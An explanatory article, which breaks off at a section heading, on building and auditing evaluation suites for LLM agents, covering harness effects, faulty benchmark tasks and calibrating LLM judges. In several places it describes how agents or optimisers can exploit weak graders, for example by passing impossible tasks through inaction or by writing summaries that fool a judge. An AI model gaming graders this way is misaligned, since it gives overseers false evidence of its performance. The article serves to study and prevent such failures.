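# Evaluation engineering for LLM agents: building evals, tuning agents against them, and keeping the scores meaningful

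## What an agent evaluation consists of and what is tuned against it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to text. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that lets it act, so it can look up an order, edit a file or send a payment, read the result, and continue from there. Teams that build agents test them with evals. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an eval as a test that gives an AI system an input and then applies grading logic to what the system does with it. Several evals with a shared purpose form an eval suite. After changing an agent, developers run the suite and compare the new score with the earlier one to decide whether to keep the change. Some teams automate this loop with a program that proposes and tests changes.

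An imaginary online shop has a support agent that handles refund requests. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery. The agent must first verify the customer's identity. It may refund up to $100 on its own and must pass anything larger to a human. The team's eval suite has 50 tasks, some of which should end in a refund and others in a refusal or a handover.

### One trial from start to finish

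A task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. In task 12, a customer called Dana received a cracked kettle nine days ago and wants her $64 back. The inputs are a database with her account, her order and an open support ticket, plus instructions for a second language model that plays Dana. The instructions include her email address, her complaint, her bad mood and the fact that she has lost the order number. The task counts as solved if the database ends up with one refund of $64 against that order and a resolved ticket.

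One attempt at a task is a trial. The evaluation harness, the infrastructure that runs the tests, loads a fresh copy of the database, starts the simulated customer and passes her first message to the agent. A separate agent harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that let a model act as an agent, and it is also used in production. It assembles the model's input from the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model first outputs a call to a tool named `verify_identity`, with Dana's email address. The model cannot access the database itself, so the agent harness executes the call, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again. In further rounds, the agent looks up her orders, fetches the refund policy, calls `process_refund` for $64 and sends a confirmation. It then writes a closing message, and the trial ends.

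Each run of an agent evaluation produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and an outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. What the agent says in the transcript may not match the outcome. For example, if the payment service timed out and `process_refund` returned an error, the agent might still write "Your refund is on its way" even though the refunds table is empty. Anthropic gives the similar example of a flight-booking agent, which succeeds only if a reservation exists in the database.

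A grader is the code, language model or person that scores a trial, and one task can have several. In Anthropic's example of a refund task much like Dana's, code checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed, and the agent called the identity check and sent a confirmation. It also checks that the refund was at most $100 and the conversation took at most ten turns. An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, checks the transcript for empathy, a clear explanation and answers based on the policy text. The team decides whether a trial must pass every grader or only reach a certain weighted total. If the agent passes 36 of the 50 tasks, its score is 72%.

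*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses on medical tasks, puts the arrangement into symbols. A harness is a triple of procedures $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$: $C_h$ selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees, $U_h$ executes its actions and updates the state, and $T_h$ ends the episode. The agent is the pair $(m, h)$ of a model and a harness. A trial on task $x$ yields a transcript $\tau$, which the task's grading function maps to a score $R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The refund team's headline number is then

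$$S(m,h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x=1}^{50} R_x(\tau_x).$$

### Why agents are harder to test than single answers

Testing whether a chatbot can state the refund window takes one question and a check for "30 days" in the reply. In Dana's task, each message depends on the ones before it, so two trials that begin identically can turn into different conversations. The agent's actions also change its environment. If it refunds the wrong order at the third step, every later step uses a database that contains the wrong refund. In some suites, the simulated user can change the environment too. One example is the telecom part of τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, explains that the simulated user there has separate tools for operating a phone, and the agent has to talk the user through changes it cannot make itself.

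Mistakes accumulate over such a sequence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) models this by assuming that each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, so $t$ steps in a row succeed with probability $p^t$. At 95% per step, a ten-step refund goes through without error about 60% of the time; at 99%, about 90%. The success rate falls to one half at $t = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 13 steps at 95% and 69 steps at 99%. Small gains per step can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks.

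Real agents don't follow this formula closely, because their accuracy varies from step to step and they sometimes correct themselves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding only as a useful null model. The evidence it gathers points to runs that either go fine or derail badly, for reasons nobody can yet predict well. How often agents recover is also unclear. *ReflectPO* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A stronger model, acting as judge, found errors in 96% of the transcripts, and by the paper's count the agent later repaired under 19% of the faulty steps. Much stronger models look better in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which coded 192 failure signals in a small set of matched runs on command-line tasks. Diagnosing or patching the fault resolved the signal in 116 of 133 cases.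 Model strength probably explains part of the gap. But *Finding the Right Fit* counted failures that the agent could see, such as an error message, whereas a judge also marks mistakes that nothing in the environment reports, such as a refund that returns "success" but was made on the wrong order.

There is also more than one way to do a task properly. The refund agent can look up the order before or after it reads the policy, and a test that insists on one sequence fails good work. Anthropic reports an extreme case from τ²-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight. The eval as written marked this as a failure, although the customer got a better result than the task's designers had planned. (The airline might see it differently, which is part of the difficulty.)

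### What a team adjusts

Every part of the agent is open to change.

| Layer | In the refund agent | A change the team might try |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the LLM that picks each next step | switch vendors, or train the model on support conversations |
| Prompt | the shop's written instructions | state that the 30 days run from delivery |
| Context | the history, order data and policy text present at each call | add the delivery date, drop old messages |
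| Tools | `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and their descriptions | rename a confusing parameter |
| Control code | the loop that executes calls, retries and stops | block refunds until the identity check succeeds |

All the layers below the model belong to the agent harness. The layers interact, so the gains from tuning each one separately can't simply be added up. Li and colleagues ran five models in four configurable harnesses. On 63 tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. A team that chose Claude based on the OpenHands results and then moved to PI would have the weaker model for these tasks.

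Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, give reason for caution about such comparisons. They ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and reran many of the combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, whether they swapped the harness or repeated the same run. No harness led consistently. Li and colleagues scored only one run per task, so some of their smaller differences may be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain one model's drop from 36 to 19. Liu and Han also found real effects in particular pairings. With Qwen3.8-27B, one harness fell 8 to 9 points behind the other two on a much larger task set. Researchers still dispute how large harness effects are in general, but they agree that the effects depend on the model, so a score belongs to a model and a harness together. *Stop Comparing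 LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects for this reason to leaderboards that credit the whole score to the model.

To judge a new tool description, a team has to run the whole agent, and it naturally uses the suite it already has. One suite therefore becomes the common standard for every layer of the agent, in research as well. *MUA-RL* (2025) trains the model by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users, while *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) rewrites the tool descriptions to suit an unchanged model. Both measure the result on τ-bench.

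An error in the suite then affects every layer too. Suppose the success criteria for task 31 mistakenly require a refund for a blender that arrived 45 days ago, when the policy allows refunds only within 30 days. An agent that follows the policy fails. A developer reads the failed transcript and adds a line to the prompt about leniency with late claims, and the task passes. Removing the date check from `process_refund` has the same result. When the team compares models, the one that ignores the policy more readily gains two points, and if the team trains a model on these scores, the training rewards ignoring the policy. The team varies $m$ and $h$ in the formula above but treats $R_x$ as given, so the procedure doesn't correct a wrong $R_x$.

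Such errors are not rare. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-bench as having known faults in grading or specification. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26, some of the faulty answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. One agent on the leaderboard for the original version scores 58.8%, or a little over 29 tasks out of 50. Only 26 tasks have no known faults, so some of its passes must come from faulty ones.

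### Two older practices behind eval-driven development

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for something the software cannot do yet, writes code until the test passes, and keeps the test to catch later breakage. Anthropic recommends the same order for agents and calls it eval-driven development. Developers first build evals for planned capabilities, then iterate until the agent does well on them. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) compares the practice to continuous integration, in which developers check each change to the source code with deterministic tests. For an agent, the tests cover prompts, policy files and tool bindings as well as code.

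The second practice comes from machine learning, where researchers fit a model to one part of their data and measure it on another, because a model can memorise what it has seen. The practice also applies to a harness, even when nobody trains a model. In December 2025 the Princeton leaderboard withdrew one agent's results on *TAU-bench Airline*. The agent's harness included worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of them came from the test set.

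The two practices conflict over whether developers should look at the test while building the system. Programmers are supposed to read the test and write code that passes it, since it defines what the code must do. In machine learning, the test is a sample used to estimate performance on other cases, so researchers are supposed to avoid looking at it during development. Developers use the 50 refund tasks both to define what the agent should do and to estimate how well it will handle thousands of conversations that nobody has written down.

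A software test usually also has a stable specification and one correct answer. Xia and colleagues propose a process model for agents that requires neither, called evaluation-driven development and operations (EDDOps). *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) cites their work for the growing movement towards evaluation-driven development. In this model, a team first writes an evaluation plan based on user goals, legal and ethical requirements and the initial design. It then develops test cases with the help of public benchmarks, domain experts and synthetic data. It evaluates the agent offline before release and online in live use, then analyses the results and improves the agent, either immediately during operation or in a later redesign. The team also uses the results to update the plan and the test cases, so the specification changes along with the agent. In the refund shop,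 the team adds task 51 after a wave of complaints about gift-card purchases. If the shop extends its refund window to 60 days, task 31 becomes right, but every answer key that depends on the old limit becomes wrong.

The evidence for EDDOps mainly shows that teams can work this way. Xia and colleagues tried it on an assistant for Australian tax professionals, but only before deployment. A later implementation, *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), used 15 single-turn cases and 9 longer scenarios to check the architecture, not as statistical proof. The tax assistant does illustrate how a task can lack a single correct answer. Tax compliance questions often have a yes-or-no answer, but good tax advice depends on how much risk the client will accept.

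Even when a task has one correct answer, an agent may give it in one run and not in the next. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* sets the model's sampling temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, but still averages five runs because the simulated customer varies. In Liu and Han's experiments, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 22 of the 45 hardest tasks in one run and 19 in the next, using the same harness. This variation is normal for an agent, whereas a programmer whose test passed and then failed on unchanged code would call the test flaky and repair it. The team therefore has to make decisions using scores that can change even when the agent and harness stay the same.

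The refund team thus uses the same 50 tasks to measure the agent and to guide every change to it. A higher score may mean that the agent handles refunds better or only that it fits those tasks and their graders more closely, and the team cannot tell which from the score alone. This hazard is known as Goodhart's law.

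## Writing test tasks and finding the broken ones

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and reports that many teams delay building evals because they think they need hundreds. A small suite is enough early in development because each change to the agent tends to have a large, visible effect. Later improvements are smaller, so developers need more tasks, and harder ones, to detect them. Before launch, developers can turn the checks they already do by hand into tasks. After launch, they can add tasks based on failures reported in the bug tracker and support queue.

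### From complaints to causes

Customers describe the same fault in different ways, so their complaints don't convert directly into a good list of test tasks. In error analysis, someone reads the transcripts of failed conversations and writes down the first thing that went wrong in each, since later mistakes often follow from it. They then group the notes by cause and count the notes in each group.

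Suppose the refund team reads 60 failed conversations. In 24, the agent counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. In 15, it refunded a whole order when one item was broken, and in 9 it gave up after the payment service timed out. The remaining 12 have little in common. Some of the 24 customers complained about an unfair policy and others about a rude agent, so sorting by topic would have separated failures that had the same cause. The team now knows it needs several tasks with a long gap between order and delivery.

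The same kind of reading works for a benchmark. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Snorkel AI examined 195 transcripts from a coding benchmark to find out why Claude Opus 5, which came second overall, did well and where it still failed.

### Whether to write evals before the feature

Practitioners disagree about whether error analysis has to come first. Anthropic, which favours eval-driven development, argues that two engineers may read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently, and that writing the tasks forces them to agree. A team that waits has to infer its success criteria from a live system. Anthropic also builds features that today's models handle only passably, in the hope that models will handle them better in a few months. The evals for these features start with a low pass rate, and rerunning them on each new model shows which features it handles well.

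In *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) answer "Generally no." They argue that conventional software fails in fairly predictable ways, whereas a language model can fail in endlessly many, so developers can't foresee what will break. Developers who try get stuck deciding what to evaluate, or spend their time on metrics that are unrelated to quality. Husain and Shankar recommend reading transcripts first and writing evals for the errors found there, but only if the failure matters enough to justify the effort. They make an exception for constraints where everybody knows what success looks like, such as "never mention competitors."

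Neither side offers data, and their practices differ less than their advice suggests, since Anthropic's own starter tasks come from observed failures. They are also partly discussing different things. The refund shop knows before building the agent that it must verify identity and may not refund more than $100 on its own, and those rules fall under Husain and Shankar's exception. But nobody would have guessed that the agent would confuse order dates with delivery dates. The two sides disagree mainly about vaguer qualities such as a helpful tone. Anthropic would have the team define these early, to find out whether its members agree, while Husain and Shankar would wait until transcripts showed a problem. Waiting seems safer when the team also plans to tune the agent against the eval, because a wrong guess about what matters then changes the agent too.

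### Writing a fair task

Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. They should also be able to pass it themselves. The task "A customer received a damaged kettle recently and wants her money back" fails this standard because one expert would refund her and the other would ask for the delivery date.

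Everything the grader checks must follow from the task description. Anthropic gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one folder, an agent can write a correct script and still fail.

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a Terminal-Bench reviewer traces many bad tasks to habits people pick up from writing prompts. Prompt writers add hints and repeat instructions because the agent is supposed to succeed. In a benchmark task, hints give away part of the answer, and each extra sentence may add a requirement that the tests don't cover. The reviewer also objects to tasks that are hard only because of clerical requirements, such as one where an agent fails for putting a dollar sign in a field meant for a plain number. Tests should check the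 result and leave the method open. Some Terminal-Bench submissions tested whether Pandas, a data-analysis library, was installed, although the task didn't ask for it.

The next step is to write a reference solution, a known answer that should pass every grader. For Dana's cracked kettle, this could be a script that verifies her identity, finds her order, refunds $64 and closes the ticket. If the script fails, something is wrong with the task, the environment or a grader. If it passes, the task is solvable, but it could still be unfair. Dana has lost her order number, and a script that starts by refunding order 48213 would pass even if the agent had no way to find that number. The Terminal-Bench reviewer therefore wants reference solutions to include the investigation as well as the fix.

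A suite also has to test both when an agent should do something and when it shouldn't. If all 50 refund tasks involved customers who deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would score 100%. If only 25 of them deserved one, the same agent would score 50%. When Anthropic built evals for web search in its Claude app, testing only questions that need a search could have produced an agent that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions the model should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. They needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval to find a balance between searching too much and too little.

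### Task validity and outcome validity

A reference solution shows that a grader accepts one correct attempt. It doesn't show that the grader rejects bad attempts, or that only a capable agent can pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, separate these requirements in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience. A sound eval needs two equivalences:

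$$\text{agent has the capability} \iff \text{agent completes the task} \iff \text{grader passes it}$$

Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. It fails if an agent can complete the task by a shortcut, or if a capable agent can't complete it because a tool is down. Outcome validity means that the grader passes good work and rejects bad work.

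The checklist turns both into practical checks. For task validity, developers should clear leftover data between trials, keep agents from accessing the answers, freeze the environment at release and run an automatic reference solution. They should also look for odd patterns in pilot runs, such as agents failing only the easy tasks, which may be impossible, or passing only the hard ones, which may have a shortcut. For graders that inspect a database, the answer key should cover every acceptable end state, and the grader should check that other records haven't changed. In Dana's task, that second check would catch an agent that refunded another customer's order as well as her kettle. The checklist also covers reporting, including statistical uncertainty and comparison with simple baselines.

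Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. These counts don't distinguish large faults from small ones, so the measured effects on scores are more informative. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a ticket that allows no changes. The correct result for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, scores were overestimated by at most 5.2%.

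The τ-bench fault also complicates the advice about balance. A suite needs tasks that should end in a refusal, but if the grader only compares databases, silence counts as a refusal. The refund team could require in addition that the agent read the policy and told the customer why she wouldn't get her money. (Zhu and colleagues first present this fault as a failure of task validity, then list it under two outcome checks, so the distinction is less tidy in use than on paper.)

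Faults can lower scores as well. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, graded some tasks by looking for particular elements on live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues checked, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered the score of the agent they tested by 28 percentage points. The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. The benchmark had given credit for one kind of database attack if the word SLEEP appeared in the log, whether or not the database had executed the command. This fault alone inflated results by 32.5%.

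Other developers now use the checklist to review their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark of scientific machine learning and reports one main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Such self-assessments are useful to readers, but they depend on developers spotting their own mistakes.

### How often published tasks are broken

Several audits have examined well-known benchmarks task by task, but the defect rates they report are hard to compare because the auditors chose their samples differently.

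SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source software, and each attempt has to pass the tests that programmers wrote for the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 of the 500, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

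Those faults mostly cause the tests to reject correct work. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accept only one implementation. For example, one task is to resolve a bug report by making a tool called pyreverse read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a working fix fails if it gives the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the task doesn't describe. The original fix for one mathematics library resolved three issues, but the task describes only one of them and the tests check all three.

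The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model struggled with them. That amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500 if the rest are sound. Some of the rest may also be broken, because an audit of failures can find tests that reject good work but is likely to miss tests that accept bad work. Zhu and colleagues cite a separate study of SWE-bench Verified in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes.

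OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

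Most of these faults again penalise good work, through overly strict tests or missing requirements. But this audit also covered tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of the benchmark in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same close review, so the true total could be higher.

Agents sometimes pass broken tasks. The best models solve 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 73% of the benchmark is sound. At least 7 points of that score must therefore come from broken tasks. Some of these passes are due to weak tests. In others, the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered it from training. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that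 the task description left out, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it.

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, shows how faults in tasks can stay hidden until agents improve. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and eventually 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to both corrected grading and a less restrictive harness. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the team that ran the evaluation, switching to the Claude Code harness raised the score to 78%, and correcting nine tasks raised it to 95%. The benchmark's developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a statistical interval around their results. If all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had zero width, and an answer with slightly different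 rounding failed. Nobody noticed while the best agents scored around 20%, because few got far enough to be marked wrong for their rounding.

A later audit looked at successes too. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used language models to screen transcripts and then read the suspicious ones themselves. They checked whether the agent had in fact done the work correctly in failed trials, whether it had really reproduced the paper in passed trials, and whether the answer was already in a file. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. On their corrected version, Opus 4.5 scored 90% with Claude Code and 82% with the old harness, a much smaller gap than the original 78% and 42%. The two versions share only some of their tasks, so the comparison is rough, but faulty tasks may have accounted for part of the apparent harness effect.

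The most detailed before-and-after figures on repairing tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its developers had reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and had tried to cheat on them, yet within months users had filed over 50 reports of defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent collect the evidence on each task, a second classify any defect and propose a repair, and a third challenge the proposal and run the reference solution. Human maintainers made the final decisions and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had more than one fault. In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time.

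Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and new versions. The average pass rates for a few of the repaired tasks show how differently the defects behaved:

| Task | Main fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | instructions and tests disagreed | 5% | 80% |
| sam-cell-seg | instructions and tests disagreed | 0% | 53% |
| crack-7z-hash | too little time and memory | 75% | 87% |
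| fix-git | instructions and tests disagreed | 98% | 95% |
| overfull-hbox | broken build let wrong answers pass | 53% | 37% |

Anthropic treats a 0% pass rate over many trials as a sign of a broken task. No agent had solved three of the tasks repaired here, and all three became solvable after the repairs, which supports the rule. But the rule would have missed the other 25 repaired tasks, including fix-git, which almost every agent passed.

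Overall scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This is reassuring for comparisons between strong and weak agents, but less so for close ones. Individual agents still moved by up to three places, and a team tuning its own agent usually compares versions that are much closer than that.

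Time limits had a large effect too. More than half of all failed trials on the repaired benchmark ended in a timeout. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in a slower harness than in a faster one, and a longer limit closed most of the gap. For the tasks they repaired, Buchanan and colleagues set limits that give the reference solution at least one and a half times the resources it needs.

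Language models make such audits affordable, but they still need supervision. Of the tasks that the workflow flagged, 57% were on the final list of repairs, and it flagged 71% of the tasks on that list. The workflow had helped to create the list, so these figures may overstate its accuracy. In a test on 34 tasks from another collection, human reviewers confirmed 12 of its 14 flags but also found defects that it had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

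### How a broken task misdirects tuning

METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had several tasks in its time-horizon benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. If the target was 0.90, for example, an agent that stopped at exactly 0.90 would fail. Anthropic, whose own models lost points because of this mismatch, reports that models that followed the instructions failed, while models that ignored the target did better.

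As with the blender refund in task 31, adding a line to the prompt, here "always go beyond the stated target," would raise the score. But with that line, an agent later asked to cut a company's cloud bill to $500 a month might keep switching off servers after reaching the target. Sound tasks elsewhere in the suite only partly protect against this, because the score still goes up if the new line makes the agent pass three more faulty tasks and fail two more sound ones.

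A broken task's effect on tuning depends on the defect. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` rewards an agent for knowing that name, which is useless on the next bug. A grader that passes an empty reply rewards doing less, so tuning on τ-bench's impossible tasks could make an agent give up too readily. A task that every version of the agent fails doesn't help a developer choose between versions, but it can still waste a lot of their time.

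That waste grows as the agent improves. Suppose 5 of the refund team's 50 tasks are impossible. When the agent passes 25 tasks, the impossible ones make up a fifth of its failures. When it passes 42, they make up five of the remaining eight, so most of the failed transcripts developers read come from tasks the agent could never pass. Checking whether a task is broken before changing the agent therefore matters more as scores rise. The Terminal-Bench reviewer suggests running a task five times and looking for what the failures have in common. In one case, GPT-5 kept opening a text editor that it couldn't operate, which was a weakness of the agent. If five attempts fail the same test with five reasonable solutions, the test is more likely to be at fault.

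A team that finds a mismatch can change either the instructions or the test. Z.ai, which published an earlier corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, usually added the missing requirement to the instructions. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the test to accept any correct solution, reasoning that spelling out what the grader checks gives away part of the answer. For the query-optimize task, however, they changed the instructions to say that the database file must stay identical byte for byte, which the test already required. For the refund team, the choice depends on whether the shop cares about the requirement. If customers need a confirmation email, the instructions should say so. If the test only expects certain wording in the email, the test should change. Either way, the team has to rerun the previous version of the agent on the repaired suite before comparing scores, or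 it will credit its latest prompt with points that came from the repairs.

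## Grading with code, language models and people

Even a well-written task needs a grader that can distinguish good trials from bad ones. The team could grade Dana's refund with a database check, an LLM judge or a human reviewer.

The database check is fast and cheap, and it always gives the same database the same grade. But it doesn't measure tone, and it rejects acceptable results that its author didn't foresee, such as two refunds of $32 instead of one of $64. It also needs an answer key, which the team has for its 50 tasks but not for live conversations.

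An LLM judge compares the transcript with a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the agent explained its decision clearly". It can grade wording that nobody anticipated, but it costs more than code and its verdicts can vary or be wrong. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when the transcript contains too little information. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) advises using pass-or-fail verdicts instead of scores from 1 to 5 where possible.

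A human reviewer, such as an experienced support worker, can notice problems that neither the rubric nor the answer key covers. But reading transcripts is slow and expensive, so Anthropic recommends code where possible, LLM judges where code is too rigid, and people mainly to check the judges.

### Outcome, path and partial credit

The database check grades the outcome, but a grader can also examine the steps the agent took. Requiring one fixed sequence would fail good work, but some steps are essential. If an agent refunds Dana without verifying her identity, the refunds table is still correct, so the database check would miss the skipped step. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of τ²-bench's airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database matched the answer key. The refund team can require a successful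 identity check before any refund and leave the order of the other steps open.

A judge can grade an agent's steps only if it receives them. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four types of fault didn't change the final reply. A small judge model that received only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Its input was the same for the fault-free runs, and it flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 fault-free runs. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than planted ones, but comparing results on faulty and fault-free runs is a useful test for any judge.

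Grading the path also allows partial credit. An agent that verifies Dana's identity and finds her order but fails at the payment is closer to working than one that fails at the first step, and Anthropic recommends that scores reflect this. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, uses an LLM judge to decide which subgoal the agent was pursuing at each step and whether it made progress.

Partial credit can hide serious failures when points are added up to decide whether a trial passes. Suppose the identity check is worth 20 points, the refund 40, the confirmation email 10 and a clear explanation 30, and a trial passes with 75. An agent that skips the identity check but does everything else gets 80 points and passes. Requiring a pass from every grader would fail that agent, but it would also reject more good trials by mistake. Five graders that each wrongly reject 5% of good trials,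 independently of one another, together accept only 77% of them. A hybrid reduces both problems by requiring the identity check, the refund amount and the order to be right, and using a weighted score for the remaining criteria.

### Checking a judge against hand-labelled transcripts

Husain recommends testing an LLM judge like a classifier. People label 100 outputs as pass or fail. The team develops the judge's prompt on some of them and uses the rest to measure two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails.

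Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be misleading. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 62 trials, 52 of which had failed. A rule that marks every trial as failed is right 84% of the time on this set, more often than any of the LLM judges tested. Its TNR is 1 and its TPR is 0, so it's useless for finding successful trials.

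The two rates also let the team correct the score. If $\theta$ is the true pass rate, the judge passes a share TPR of the good trials and a share $1-\text{TNR}$ of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

$$p = \text{TPR}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{TNR})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of transaction agents in live use, also argues that teams should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, rather than only report the two together.

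Suppose the refund team's judge has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70, and it passes 80% of trials. The true rate is $(0.80 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.50/0.65$, or about 77%. The team then tunes the agent and the observed rate rises to 90%. If the TNR on the new outputs has fallen to 0.30, the true rate is $0.20/0.25$, or 80%. The score has gone up by ten points and the agent has improved by three. For 1,000 trials, the numbers look like this:

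| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Good trials | 769 | 800 |
| Good trials that the judge passes | 731 | 760 |
| Bad trials | 231 | 200 |
| Bad trials that the judge passes | 69 | 140 |
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 90% |
| True pass rate | 77% | 80% |

The TNR can fall like this even when the judge stays the same. For example, a new line in the agent's prompt might ask it to close with a warm, detailed summary, which would make some failed trials read like successes. An automatic optimiser can find such weaknesses in the judge by trial and error.

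Applying the old correction to the new outputs makes things worse. With the original TNR of 0.70, the formula turns the observed 90% into 92%, so the team would believe it had gained 15 points. The team therefore has to label a fresh sample of the tuned agent's transcripts and remeasure both rates.

The correction also needs many labels. A random sample of 100 transcripts from the untuned agent contains only about 23 failures from which to estimate the TNR. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, and an observed pass rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval narrower than ten points requires about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited judged trials. The team can save some effort by deliberately labelling extra failures, because the formula uses separate rates for good and bad trials.

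A weak judge makes the estimate unstable no matter how the team collects its labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the correction's denominator, $\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1$, known as Youden's J. In the refund example, J falls from 0.65 to 0.25 after tuning, so a one-point error in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by four points instead of about one and a half.

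### Whether a judge's errors change with the agent

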